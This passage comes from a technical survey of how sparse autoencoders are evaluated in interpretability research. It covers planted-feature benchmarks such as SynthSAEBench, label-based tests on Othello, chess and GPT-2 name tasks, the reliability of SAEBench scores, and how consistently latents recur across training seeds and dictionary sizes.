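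Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether this happens at scale by placing the same number of features in spaces of 256 to 1,536 dimensions, where fewer dimensions mean more overlap. As overlap increased, matching pursuit's explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. Explained variance fell for every other design. Matching pursuit's probably rose because a crowded dictionary nearly always contains a direction close to whatever remains to be reconstructed. This may also be why simple encoders have been hard to beat, since a more powerful encoder can find combinations unrelated to the planted features.

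*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a result that matching pursuit can identify the right components even when directions overlap strongly, provided that the overlaps stay within small groups. SynthSAEBench does not meet this condition, because each direction overlaps slightly with a great many others. The result also assumes that the directions are already known, and finding which of them are present is easier than learning them.

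### A protocol with no recovery

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports the most discouraging results. The mathematician Lionel Levine had proposed the experiment in a research agenda that fixed the data, objective, optimiser and definitions of success in advance. Theory predicts that when one feature occurs only with another, the best dictionary is the absorbed one from the dog example, in which one latent merges the two directions. The experiment was meant to find where autoencoders stop recovering the features separately and start merging them in this way.

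The data contain 256 random directions in 64 dimensions. A feature is normally present in one sample in 32, so about eight occur at once, each with a strength between 1 and 2. Some features form pairs in which the child appears only when its parent does, in one sample in 1,024. Plascencia trained ordinary ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, using 20 random starting points for each of ten settings.

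A run achieved full recovery if each of the 256 features had its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. A merge was a latent almost identical to a positive mixture of two features, with a cosine of no more than 0.9 with either. None of the 200 runs achieved full recovery or contained a merge, although reconstruction was nearly perfect in all of them. Across all runs, only 215 of 51,200 features had a match. The median cosine between a feature and its nearest latent ranged from 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting. The chance level for 256 random latents is at most 0.42, so the worst setting was not much better than chance.

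Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase. The number of active latents helps explain it. In the best setting with 256 latents, about 115 were active on a sample that contained about six features. With more active latents than dimensions, an autoencoder can reconstruct almost anything without learning the right directions. The L1 penalty was supposed to prevent this but didn't.

Doubling the number of updates in that setting made almost no difference, raising the median cosine from 0.727 to 0.729. The protocol computes each update from all 262,144 training samples, which is unusual, so Plascencia also tried random batches of 4,096. With these, the median cosine reached 0.739 in about one sixty-fourth of the time. He then used batches to train another 3,300 autoencoders, covering all 165 settings in the protocol, and again found no recoveries or merges. A third of these autoencoders had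 only 128 latents and could not have recovered 256 features. Increasing the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents helped more, raising the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6% in one comparison.

The lack of merging is not evidence that absorption is rare, because a latent that is far from every feature cannot be a clean mixture of two. As Plascencia points out, the experiment also does not show that training missed the best solution to its objective, because the theory covers only two features and assumes an ideal encoder.

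The results are also specific to one design and one random set of directions. The penalties may have been too weak. Adjusted for the different loss and feature strengths, the range that worked for Conjecture would be roughly 0.02 to 0.2, while the strongest penalty in this protocol was 0.01. But the match with the planted features was best at 0.003 and worse at 0.01, so a stronger penalty might not have helped.

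### Why the studies rank objectives differently

The studies differ in nearly every setting that could affect the result. The interference column gives $\sqrt{k/n}$, the typical false signal from an absent feature:

| Study | Features | Dimensions | Present per sample | Interference | Latents | Best at matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 512 | 256 | 5 | 0.14 | 512 in the main test | Only L1 tested |
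| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | 3,200 | TopK |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.21 | 4,096 | Matryoshka |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | up to 8 | 0.35 | 128 to 512 | Only L1 tested |

Crowding affects recovery but does not determine it. An L1 autoencoder succeeded at an interference of 0.14 and failed at 0.35, yet TopK recovered nearly everything at 0.45. The effect of frequency is clearer, because TopK's recovery fell from 99.9% to 43% when Korznikov and colleagues changed only how often features occurred. Matryoshka autoencoders probably benefit most from hierarchy among features. Korznikov and colleagues' data have none, so protecting general latents with nested losses gives no advantage there.

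Dictionary size affects what the score measures, because MCC on SynthSAEBench leaves out the planted features that have no matching latent. Korznikov and colleagues instead report the share of all planted features that the dictionary recovered. A design can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

These differences do not fully explain the disagreement. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so the two rankings do not conflict directly on that design. But Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench data, and Matryoshka came last. At an L0 of 100, its MMCS was 0.38, compared with 0.83 for TopK. At an L0 of 20, the scores were 0.31 and 0.64.

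The scores from Korznikov and colleagues may be hard to compare with the benchmark's MCC. If 4,096 latents had to cover all 16,384 features, each latent would have to represent about four. A latent equally close to four orthogonal features has a cosine of only 0.5 with each, so the MMCS over all the features could not reach 0.83. Korznikov and colleagues therefore probably used a much larger dictionary than the benchmark recommends, or averaged over latents instead of features.

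Training details are another possible cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's settings for synthetic data and changed how Matryoshka revives dead latents. Whether updates use the full data or batches seems to matter less, at least for the L1 autoencoders that Plascencia trained. Settling the matter would require testing all the designs on the same data, with the same dictionary size, tuning effort and matching rule. Until then, the claims that TopK is best and that Matryoshka is best each apply to a particular setup.

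### What planted data can refute

Planted data can refute a general claim with a single counterexample. Korznikov and colleagues and Plascencia both found good reconstruction with almost no recovery, so good reconstruction alone cannot show that an autoencoder found the right features. Planted data can also refute the claim that a design will recover any set of sparse, linear features. In SynthSAEBench, every design falls short of full recovery even though the features are linear by construction. Poor results can therefore occur without nonlinear features, which people sometimes blame when autoencoders do poorly on language models.

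It is less certain whether failure on planted data predicts failure on a real model. In the benchmark's documentation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that if a design cannot recover sparse linear features under controlled conditions, there is little reason to expect it to work on a language model. Their argument is reasonable if the planted data are easier than real activations in every way that matters. Korznikov and colleagues similarly say that a more realistic version of their test would only be harder, because the current one leaves out correlations.

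But the features in their test are also unusually close together. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and random directions there would have neighbours as close as those in their 100-dimensional space only if there were more than 10<sup>60</sup> of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the overlap in SynthSAEBench corresponds to about a billion features in a model of that size. That number is much more plausible, so a failure on SynthSAEBench is a stronger warning.

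Success on planted data does not show that a design will work on a real network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* says that such comparisons "establish recovery for the chosen generator". Whoever builds the generator assumes linearity and must also choose how many features there are, how often they occur and how they are related. Nobody knows these values for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also worry that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to include in a generator.

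TopK autoencoders recovered planted features almost perfectly, but this success did not carry over to a language model. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders with partly random weights remained competitive with fully trained ones. The results for Matryoshka autoencoders carried over better, since they also did well at separating concepts in language models. This is evidence about the design, but it does not show that any particular latent in a language model is a feature.

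## Matching latents to labelled concepts in trained models

Trained networks have no planted features to compare latents with, so researchers use labelled inputs as the reference. They choose a task the network does well, work out which facts about the input the task depends on, and label many inputs with those facts. They then look for latents whose activity follows the labels.

### Board positions as labels

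*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* applies this method to its Othello and chess models, which have eight layers and 512-number activations. The Othello model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and the chess model on 16 million human games from the site Lichess. The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time.

The researchers gave each position a yes-or-no label for every combination of square and piece. Both games are played on 64 squares. Chess has 12 types of piece, counting colours separately, which makes 768 labels, and Othello has two colours of disc, which makes 128. For each game they trained more than 500 autoencoders on activations from the sixth layer and scored them in two ways.

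Coverage is a best-match score based on F1. A latent $i$ counts as active when it exceeds some fraction $t$ of its maximum activity $f_i^{\max}$. For each label $g$ in the set $G$, the researchers take the latent and threshold with the highest F1, then average over labels:

$$\mathrm{Coverage}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\;\max_{t,\,i}\;F_1\big(f_i>t f_i^{\max};\,g\big)$$

Board reconstruction lets several latents share a label. The researchers use 1,000 games to find every latent that predicts a label with precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that the label is true whenever any of its latents is active and compute the F1 of the resulting board.

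| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best autoencoder | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Best autoencoder on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe trained on the labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders' reconstruction scores are much higher than their coverage. Suppose three latents are each active on a different third of the positions with a knight on f3, and on no others. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of one third, so its F1 is only 0.5, but together they identify every position with the knight there. Latents for common arrangements of pieces would behave like this. The autoencoders therefore seem to have captured most of the position without giving each piece and square its own latent.

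Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the training goals, which were sparsity and how well the model performed with reconstructed activations, but the larger dictionaries did better on both label-based scores.

For chess, the researchers added labels for strategic facts, such as whether a piece is pinned. They based these labels on their own knowledge of chess and on earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero. One latent was active when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. The researchers used no strategic labels for Othello, because the Othello model had learned from random moves.

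### A dictionary built from labels

Labels can also provide directions. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a reference dictionary for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, usually continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how it does this. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, detect the repeated name. Later heads then copy the other name instead. This process depends on the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

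To find the direction for "the other name is Mary", Makelov and colleagues averaged a component's activations over the prompts where this is true and subtracted the average over all prompts:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{other}=\text{Mary}}=\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}\mid \text{other}=\text{Mary}]-\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}]$$

If the overall average is (1, 1) and the average for Mary is (3, 1), the direction is (2, 0). The reconstruction of any activation is the overall average plus three such vectors, one for each fact. If no linear classifier can predict a fact from the activations, the vectors for that fact shrink to zero with enough data.

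A dictionary built from labels could still describe the model badly, so Makelov and colleagues tested it before turning to autoencoders. They replaced activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and checked whether the model still preferred the right name. They also subtracted the reconstructions from the activations and checked whether this preference went away. Finally, they edited activations, for instance by replacing the vector for John with the one for Mary, and checked whether the model's next word was the same as when they inserted activations from a prompt that contained Mary. The dictionary did well on all three tests.

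They then applied the tests to autoencoders, allowing each edit to change at most two latents. An autoencoder with one latent for every combination of names and order could pass the editing test without separating the three facts, because swapping that latent would replace the whole activation. They therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

Ordinary L1 autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences were markedly worse at editing than the supervised dictionary, while gated and especially TopK autoencoders came close to it. The TopK result somewhat overstates how well the method works in general, since these autoencoders used exactly three latents per activation to match the three facts, and nobody would know the right number for ordinary text. L1 autoencoders trained on general web text did worse than those trained on the task.

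### Extending the comparison with SAGE

Makelov and colleagues could rely on Wang's analysis to tell them where in the model to look. Few tasks have been studied in such detail, so Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, automated the search. They take two prompts that differ in one fact and ask how the model's preference for the right answer, $L$, would change if one connection between two components carried its value from the other prompt. Running the model separately for every connection would take too long, so they estimate the change from the gradient:

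$$\Delta L\approx(\mathbf{e}_{\text{other}}-\mathbf{e})\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{e}}L$$

Here $\mathbf{e}$ is the connection's normal value and $\mathbf{e}_{\text{other}}$ is its value on the other prompt. Venhoff and colleagues average the gradients from the two prompts. One forward and one backward pass per prompt is enough to estimate the effect of every connection. They average these estimates over 250 pairs of prompts, keep the connections with the largest effects, and build a supervised dictionary for the components that feed them.

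Makelov and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each component, which would take a lot of compute in a large model. SAGE avoids this training by using public autoencoders trained on the residual stream, the running total to which each component adds its output. It takes the latents active on this total, selects those whose decoder directions align best with the component's output, and fits their strengths to that output by least squares. Because SAGE fits the strengths instead of taking them from the encoder, the comparison tests the decoder directions more than the encoder.

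Venhoff and colleagues tested the supervised dictionary on the names task in GPT-2 Small. It scored above 0.95 when they inserted or removed its reconstructions, and more than 90% of its edits succeeded. Public autoencoders with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents did worse. For the repeated name and the order of the names, even changing 16 latents had little effect on the model's predictions.

A second task, in which the model continues a pattern from earlier in the prompt, extended the comparison to Gemma-2-2B. Edits to two latents succeeded about 5% of the time with a dictionary of 16,000 latents and 25% of the time with one of 65,000. Edits to 16 latents succeeded 40% to 50% of the time, compared with over 80% for the supervised dictionary. The supervised dictionary has an advantage because it comes from the same labels as the test, so its score is best treated as a ceiling. Gemma-2-2B is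 also small by current standards, with two billion parameters, and both tasks use fixed sentence templates.

### The standard tests in SAEBench

SAEBench, the benchmark that Karvonen and colleagues built, uses labelled concepts in more varied text. Several of its eight tests have become standard.

**Sparse probing** uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a person's profession from a biography or the programming language of a piece of code. For each task, the test finds the $k$ latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy with $k=1$ means that a single latent nearly separates the two groups, but the latent may not be specific to the concept. A latent for medical vocabulary could separate nurses from lawyers well.

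**Targeted probe perturbation** (TPP) starts with a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. Karvonen and colleagues zero the latents most relevant to one class and measure how much accuracy each classifier loses. If the classifier for nurses loses 30 percentage points and the others lose 4 on average, the difference is 26 points. A high score means that different classes depend on different small groups of latents.

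**Spurious correlation removal** (SCR) uses a classifier trained on deliberately biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. The classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. Karvonen and colleagues then set the latents most associated with gender to zero and measure how much the classifier improves at recognising profession. A high score means a few latents contain most of the information about gender and little about profession.

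Both TPP and SCR remove latents completely. Removing latents eliminates a concept only if they include nearly all the latents that carry it, whereas strengthening a few can change a model's behaviour even when many others also carry the concept.

**Absorption** uses the first letter of a word, as in *A is for Absorption*. A classifier trained on the letter supplies the reference direction $\mathbf{p}$. The test identifies the main latents for that letter, including extra ones if the feature has split. For words on which the main latents account for less of $\mathbf{p}$ than the activation contains, the score is the share of the representation that comes from other latents:

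$$\text{absorption}=\frac{\sum_{i\in \text{other}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\sum_{i\in \text{other}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}+\sum_{i\in \text{main}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}$$

In the animal example, let $\mathbf{p}$ be the animal direction. On a dog, the main animal latent is inactive and the dog latent contributes 1.41 × 0.71 ≈ 1 along $\mathbf{p}$, so the absorption score is 1. On a cat, the main latent makes the entire contribution, so the score is 0. With 75 cats and 25 dogs, the average is 0.25. SAEBench reports one minus this average, which is 0.75, so a higher reported value means less absorption. At the default settings, any other latent with a positive contribution along $\mathbf{p}$ counts as absorbing, even if the overlap is small and accidental.

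Another test, RAVEL, swaps latents between two cities and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan while still associating it with French. A high score means the edit changes one fact and leaves the others unchanged.

When Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary from 4,096 to 65,536 latents, most autoencoder designs became worse on absorption and SCR. Matryoshka autoencoders generally improved on SCR and became only slightly worse on absorption. This was part of the evidence that the success of Matryoshka autoencoders on planted features carries over to language models.

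### How reliable the scores are

That evidence depends on tests that Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found to be of very uneven quality. He first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The variation shows how large a difference between two autoencoders has to be before a single run of each can establish it with 95% confidence:

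| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing with 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was added to SAEBench later. TPP with 50 latents is almost useless for comparing single runs, because the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score.

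A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore tracked the scores of four quite different autoencoders during training, assuming that a good score should rise as they learn. TPP and SCR both fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents. SCR also fell for two of the four autoencoders at its standard setting of 10 latents.

The most direct check uses SynthSAEBench, where the planted features are known. Chanin built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR, applied them to 35 trained autoencoders, and compared the resulting rankings with MCC's. Sparse probing agreed fairly well with MCC, with rank correlations from 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks whose features were common enough for the dictionary to learn. The correlation for TPP at its standard setting was −0.03. For SCR it was 0.65 with 10 latents removed and −0.64 with 500.

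Chanin also tested an ideal autoencoder with the correct directions and activations for the 4,096 most frequent features. It ranked below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders on SCR with 10 latents, possibly because an ideal dictionary has a single latent for the unwanted feature, so removing ten also removes nine that may be useful. This would explain why SCR gets worse as more latents are removed, though Chanin did not test this explanation.

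Chanin recommends abandoning TPP and SCR, and the case against them is strong because they fail in both a language model and artificial data. The case for sparse probing is weaker. With 16 latents, its accuracy on single planted features was above 0.99 for almost every autoencoder, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so it barely separated mediocre dictionaries from good ones. The check also assumes that MCC on artificial data is a fair measure of quality. RAVEL and automatic descriptions need real language, so Chanin could not check them this way. He did not audit the absorption test.

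Small improvements are especially hard to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The other three were the 113-dataset version of sparse probing with one latent, the same test with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score. On several other tests, including SCR at its standard setting, a different variant scored best with each seed.

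Matryoshka's lead on TPP and SCR should therefore be treated as weak evidence that it separates concepts well. It also led on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, so the claim still has some support, but less than the original results suggested.

### Scoring written descriptions

Labelled concepts cover only a small fraction of a dictionary's latents, but automatic descriptions can cover all of them because they need no labels. In SAEBench, a language model reads passages on which a latent is active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description. A model then receives the description and 14 unmarked passages. Two of these activate the latent most strongly, two are other activating passages chosen in proportion to their activity, and ten are random. The model predicts which passages activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy.

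Four of the 14 passages activate the latent. If the random passages do not, a model that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time, and the average of 0.84 in Chanin's test should be compared with that baseline. Random passages are also easy to rule out, so a description that is too broad can still score well.

A latent can also have a good description without matching a reference feature, because the description is scored against the latent's own activity. For example, "animals other than dogs" perfectly describes the animal latent that doesn't activate on dogs, so this description could get full marks. But the latent still misses every dog when it is compared with the reference feature "animal". A description score also gives no information about features that have no latent.

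In SAEBench, description scores generally rose with dictionary size in every design, while absorption became worse. Larger dictionaries may have more latents that are easy to describe because each one covers a narrower set of cases, but narrow latents also leave gaps in general features.

### When the label is at fault

For every score based on labels, the experimenter chooses the concepts. If no latent matches a concept, the problem may be the label rather than the autoencoder.

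In board games, for example, a person would naturally label a disc as black or white, but Nanda and colleagues found that the Othello model represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* finds the same pattern in its latents for both games. Consider a latent that is active whenever the player to move owns the disc on a certain square. If the colours are equally common there and each side is equally often on move, half of the latent's activations will be on black discs, and it will be active on half of the black discs. Its F1 for "black disc" is therefore 0.5, although it tracks the model's own feature perfectly. Because the researchers knew about this problem from earlier work, they could avoid it by using only activations from just before white's move, when colour and ownership are equivalent.

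Even when the labels are correct, comparing them with single latents can also underrate a dictionary that represents the concepts in a different way. Makelov and colleagues describe a hypothetical dictionary that represents each name as a large vector for its typical gender plus a small correction for the individual name. If the gender vector has length 3 and the correction has length 1 at a right angle to it, the latent for "Mary" has a cosine of only 0.32 with the reference direction, even though it is active exactly when it should be. In another hypothetical dictionary, each latent stands for two names and each name activates two latents. If the names are equally common, no latent has an F1 above 0.67 for any name, but a person could still edit names by changing a few latents. Makelov and colleagues think that their autoencoders resemble this second dictionary more than any other they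 considered. They therefore judged autoencoders mainly by what edits could achieve rather than by how closely single latents matched the reference.

One argument for using labelled concepts is that some tasks can hardly be done without the information they describe. Which chess moves are legal depends on where the pieces are, and a model cannot reliably complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" without working out which name is repeated. This is a good reason to think the model must have the information, but a weaker reason to think it represents the information in the same form as the labels. An Othello model, for example, can play legally whether it represents the discs as black and white or as its own and its opponent's.

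The supervised dictionary helps close this gap, because researchers can test the labels without using an autoencoder. Makelov and colleagues found that a dictionary built from labels for the repeated name, the other name and their order approximated the model's behaviour well. Labelling the sentences by their first, second and third names seems just as natural, but the resulting dictionary approximated that behaviour poorly. If a set of labels passes this test, the network uses the information in roughly that form, and it is harder to attribute a missing match to the labels.

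In one such case, the autoencoders apparently missed a feature that the model uses, because a slightly stronger one was present. An attention head in GPT-2 Small receives information about both the repeated name and the non-repeated one, and removing either changes the model's preference for the right answer by a similar amount. At the best sparsity setting, Makelov and colleagues found a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 81% to 85% of the non-repeated names, depending on dictionary size, but for only 5% to 10% of the repeated ones. The vectors for the non-repeated names are slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, the autoencoders found more of the repeated names.

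The order of the names is harder to judge. It has only two possible values, but the autoencoders divided it among ten or more latents, which were active on small groups of sentences with no obvious shared meaning. Similar latents reappeared more often than expected by chance when the random seed or the training sentences changed. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that order may not belong in the sparsest description of the activations. They also found, using artificial data made of two clusters of points, that an autoencoder with many suitably chosen random latents could achieve a lower loss than one with a single latent for each cluster. The training objective can therefore favour splitting even when the data contain only one two-way distinction.

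For most of the concepts in SAEBench, nobody has shown that the model needs them to do its task. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same tests on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than Gemma-2-2B, and Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared. They suspect that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions only weakly. If so, the low scores on Pythia-160M are partly due to the model itself, and no change to the autoencoder would have produced the missing matches.

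## Comparing latents across seeds, sizes and training data

Researchers can compare two autoencoders trained on the same network without guessing how the network stores information, as they must when they use labels. If the network has a fixed set of features and autoencoders find them, two autoencoders that start from different random weights should learn the same dictionary, apart from the order of the latents.

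Some claims require dictionaries from different runs to agree. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Two different dictionaries cannot both be canonical. The weaker claim that a particular latent matches a feature does not require agreement, because the other run may have missed that feature.

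Agreement does not establish any of these claims, because separate runs can all be wrong in the same way. In the dog example, the absorbed dictionary has a lower loss than the correct one, so well-trained runs should all end up with the absorbed dictionary and agree perfectly on a wrong answer. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, returns the same directions every time on the same data, yet few researchers consider them features.

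Balagansky and colleagues used the Gemma Scope autoencoders to match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the DeepMind team that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same random seed, which probably explains part of the match.

### Runs that differ only in the seed

For their main test, Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and the figure was 30% in the larger dictionaries for Llama 3 8B. Most cosines were either high or low, so a slightly different threshold would probably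 not change the result much.

After seven more runs, which brought the total to nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the others. This share fell slowly with each added run, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that falls to zero.

Some of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its assigned partner in the other run had an alignment of only 0.10 with it and was active on fragments of words, often in other languages. Latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but anyone who trains only one autoencoder will miss some interpretable latents.

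Larger dictionaries agreed less, and so did dictionaries that allowed more active latents per input. Longer training increased agreement.

### An average similarity of 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic figure in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their position paper. They compare the decoders of two runs using MCC, the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching. Pairwise MCC reached about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, the same model in which Paulo and Belrose found 42% of latents shared.

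The average cosine and the share of pairs above a threshold measure different things. If 70% of pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the rest 0.38, the average would be 0.80, but only 70% would pass a threshold of 0.7. Requiring the encoders to agree as well would lower the share further. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share both with this requirement and for decoders alone, which makes it easier to compare results between papers.

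The choice of measure probably does not explain the whole gap. In one comparison by Song and colleagues, about 83% of matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, which suggests that their runs were more alike than those of Paulo and Belrose. Their dictionaries had 16,384 latents, half as many as Paulo and Belrose used, and smaller dictionaries agree more. Song and colleagues also tried many training settings and kept those with the highest pairwise MCC, so their 0.80 shows what tuning can achieve rather than what an arbitrary public autoencoder is likely to have. However, they trained on only 500 million tokens, which would tend to lower agreement.

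The papers also disagree about which design is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones on GPT-2, even at the same sparsity. They note that earlier studies of GPT-2 with L1 autoencoders, including Leask and colleagues', had found over 90% of latents shared. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had also reported that its training was robust to a change of seed. Song and colleagues instead found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent of seven designs. The difference may come from the model or the tuning, and neither paper settles which.

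Song and colleagues propose pairwise MCC as a substitute for recovery when nobody knows the true features. On their planted data, with 16 features and 16 latents, the two scores rose and fell together during training. TopK autoencoders ended at 0.97 against the planted features. When the dictionary was the wrong size, the scores came apart:

| Latents | Planted features | MCC with planted features | Pairwise MCC |
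|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the first row, nearly every planted feature has a good match, but half the latents are spare, and different runs use them differently. Agreement between runs can therefore be low even when recovery is good.

Song and colleagues describe pairwise MCC as a practical lower bound on recovery because it was the lower score in both rows. But the features in their tests had no hierarchy. If two runs both learned the absorbed animal and dog latents, their pairwise MCC would be 1, while their MCC with the planted features would be 0.85, the average of 1.00 and 0.71. A high pairwise MCC is good evidence of recovery only if the right dictionary scores best on the training objective.

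### Where the disagreement lies

Rare latents account for much of the disagreement. In Song and colleagues' TopK autoencoders, the average cosine similarity between partners was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. This fits their experiments with planted features of unequal frequency, in which common features received a disproportionate share of the latents. But Paulo and Belrose also found a fair number of frequent latents without partners, so frequency doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

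Latents with no match in another run may still cover the same part of activation space. As in the earlier rotation example, one run's directions could be another's rotated by 45 degrees within the same plane, and no latent would then match at better than 0.71. Gerasimov and colleagues find this pattern on a larger scale, with the unstable latents lying mostly in lower-dimensional subspaces that do recur across runs. This suggests that the data determine these subspaces but not how the latents divide them. Many of the unstable latents respond to rare surface details of the text.

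Lan and colleagues likewise found partial agreement when they compared the overall arrangement of latents. Dictionaries trained on the same layer of Pythia-70M with two different seeds had an average similarity of 0.376, on a scale where a dictionary compared with itself scores 1.

Researchers can also build stability into the method. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that sum to 1, which keeps the directions within the range of the data. The paper tests the method on vision models, where small changes to the training data had led ordinary autoencoders to learn noticeably different dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pool the distinct latents from several runs into one dictionary, which made the result more stable without reducing explained variance.

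In either case, a constraint can make runs agree by ruling out alternatives, and those may include the true features. A gain in stability therefore doesn't by itself show that the runs have found the true features.

### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

Dictionaries of different sizes cannot be matched one to one, so researchers need another way to tell whether the larger one's extra latents contain anything new. Bussmann and Leask used a method called stitching, in which they moved latents from one autoencoder into another and measured the reconstruction error.

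Suppose a small dictionary has a latent for "animal" but none for "bridge". Adding a "bridge" latent from a larger dictionary lowers the error on inputs about bridges, because the reconstruction now includes a component it lacked. If the added latent is a second one for "animal", the reconstruction includes the animal direction twice and the error rises.

They took two autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with 768 and 1,536 latents, and added each latent of the larger to the smaller one at a time. They called a latent novel if its cosine with every latent in the smaller dictionary was 0.7 or less, and a reconstruction latent otherwise:

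| | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| Novel latents (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction latents (879) | 281 | 598 |

One novel latent was active on the phrase "make sure". The nearest latent in the smaller dictionary, which was active on words such as "suggest" and "note", had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with it. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced the error by almost 10%, so that dictionary was missing information and not just describing it more coarsely. Different seeds could also produce unmatched latents, but if over 90% of latents recur between seeds in autoencoders like these, seed differences would explain only a small part of the 43% that were novel.

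The cosine is much more reliable for novel latents than for reconstruction latents. Nearly a third of the reconstruction latents reduced the error when added, so a cosine above 0.7 does not guarantee that the smaller dictionary already contains the information. Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 for two Gemma Scope autoencoders, so the boundary between the groups also varies from model to model.

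Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts rather than be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues link every pair of latents whose cosine similarity exceeds the threshold and swap each connected group as a whole. They moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average, and the swaps usually also reduced L0.

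Many of the groups showed ordinary splitting. In others, a latent in the larger dictionary resembled two or more in the smaller one, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". To examine such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-autoencoder rewrote each of the 49,152 directions as a sum of about four directions from a set of 2,304 more basic ones. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

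A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size. Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones are not atomic, so no size gives the canonical list. The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large ones are not atomic, because the meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and a sparse method will find shared parts in related directions whether or not the network builds "Einstein" from them.

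### Comparing different language models

Agreement between different language models is harder to attribute to an accident of training one network. Lan and colleagues paired latents across models by their activity and found that the paired latents had more similar arrangements than random pairings. However, a moderate score between different models may reflect the instability of the autoencoders as much as any difference between the models, since two autoencoders trained with different seeds on the same layer of one model scored 0.376.

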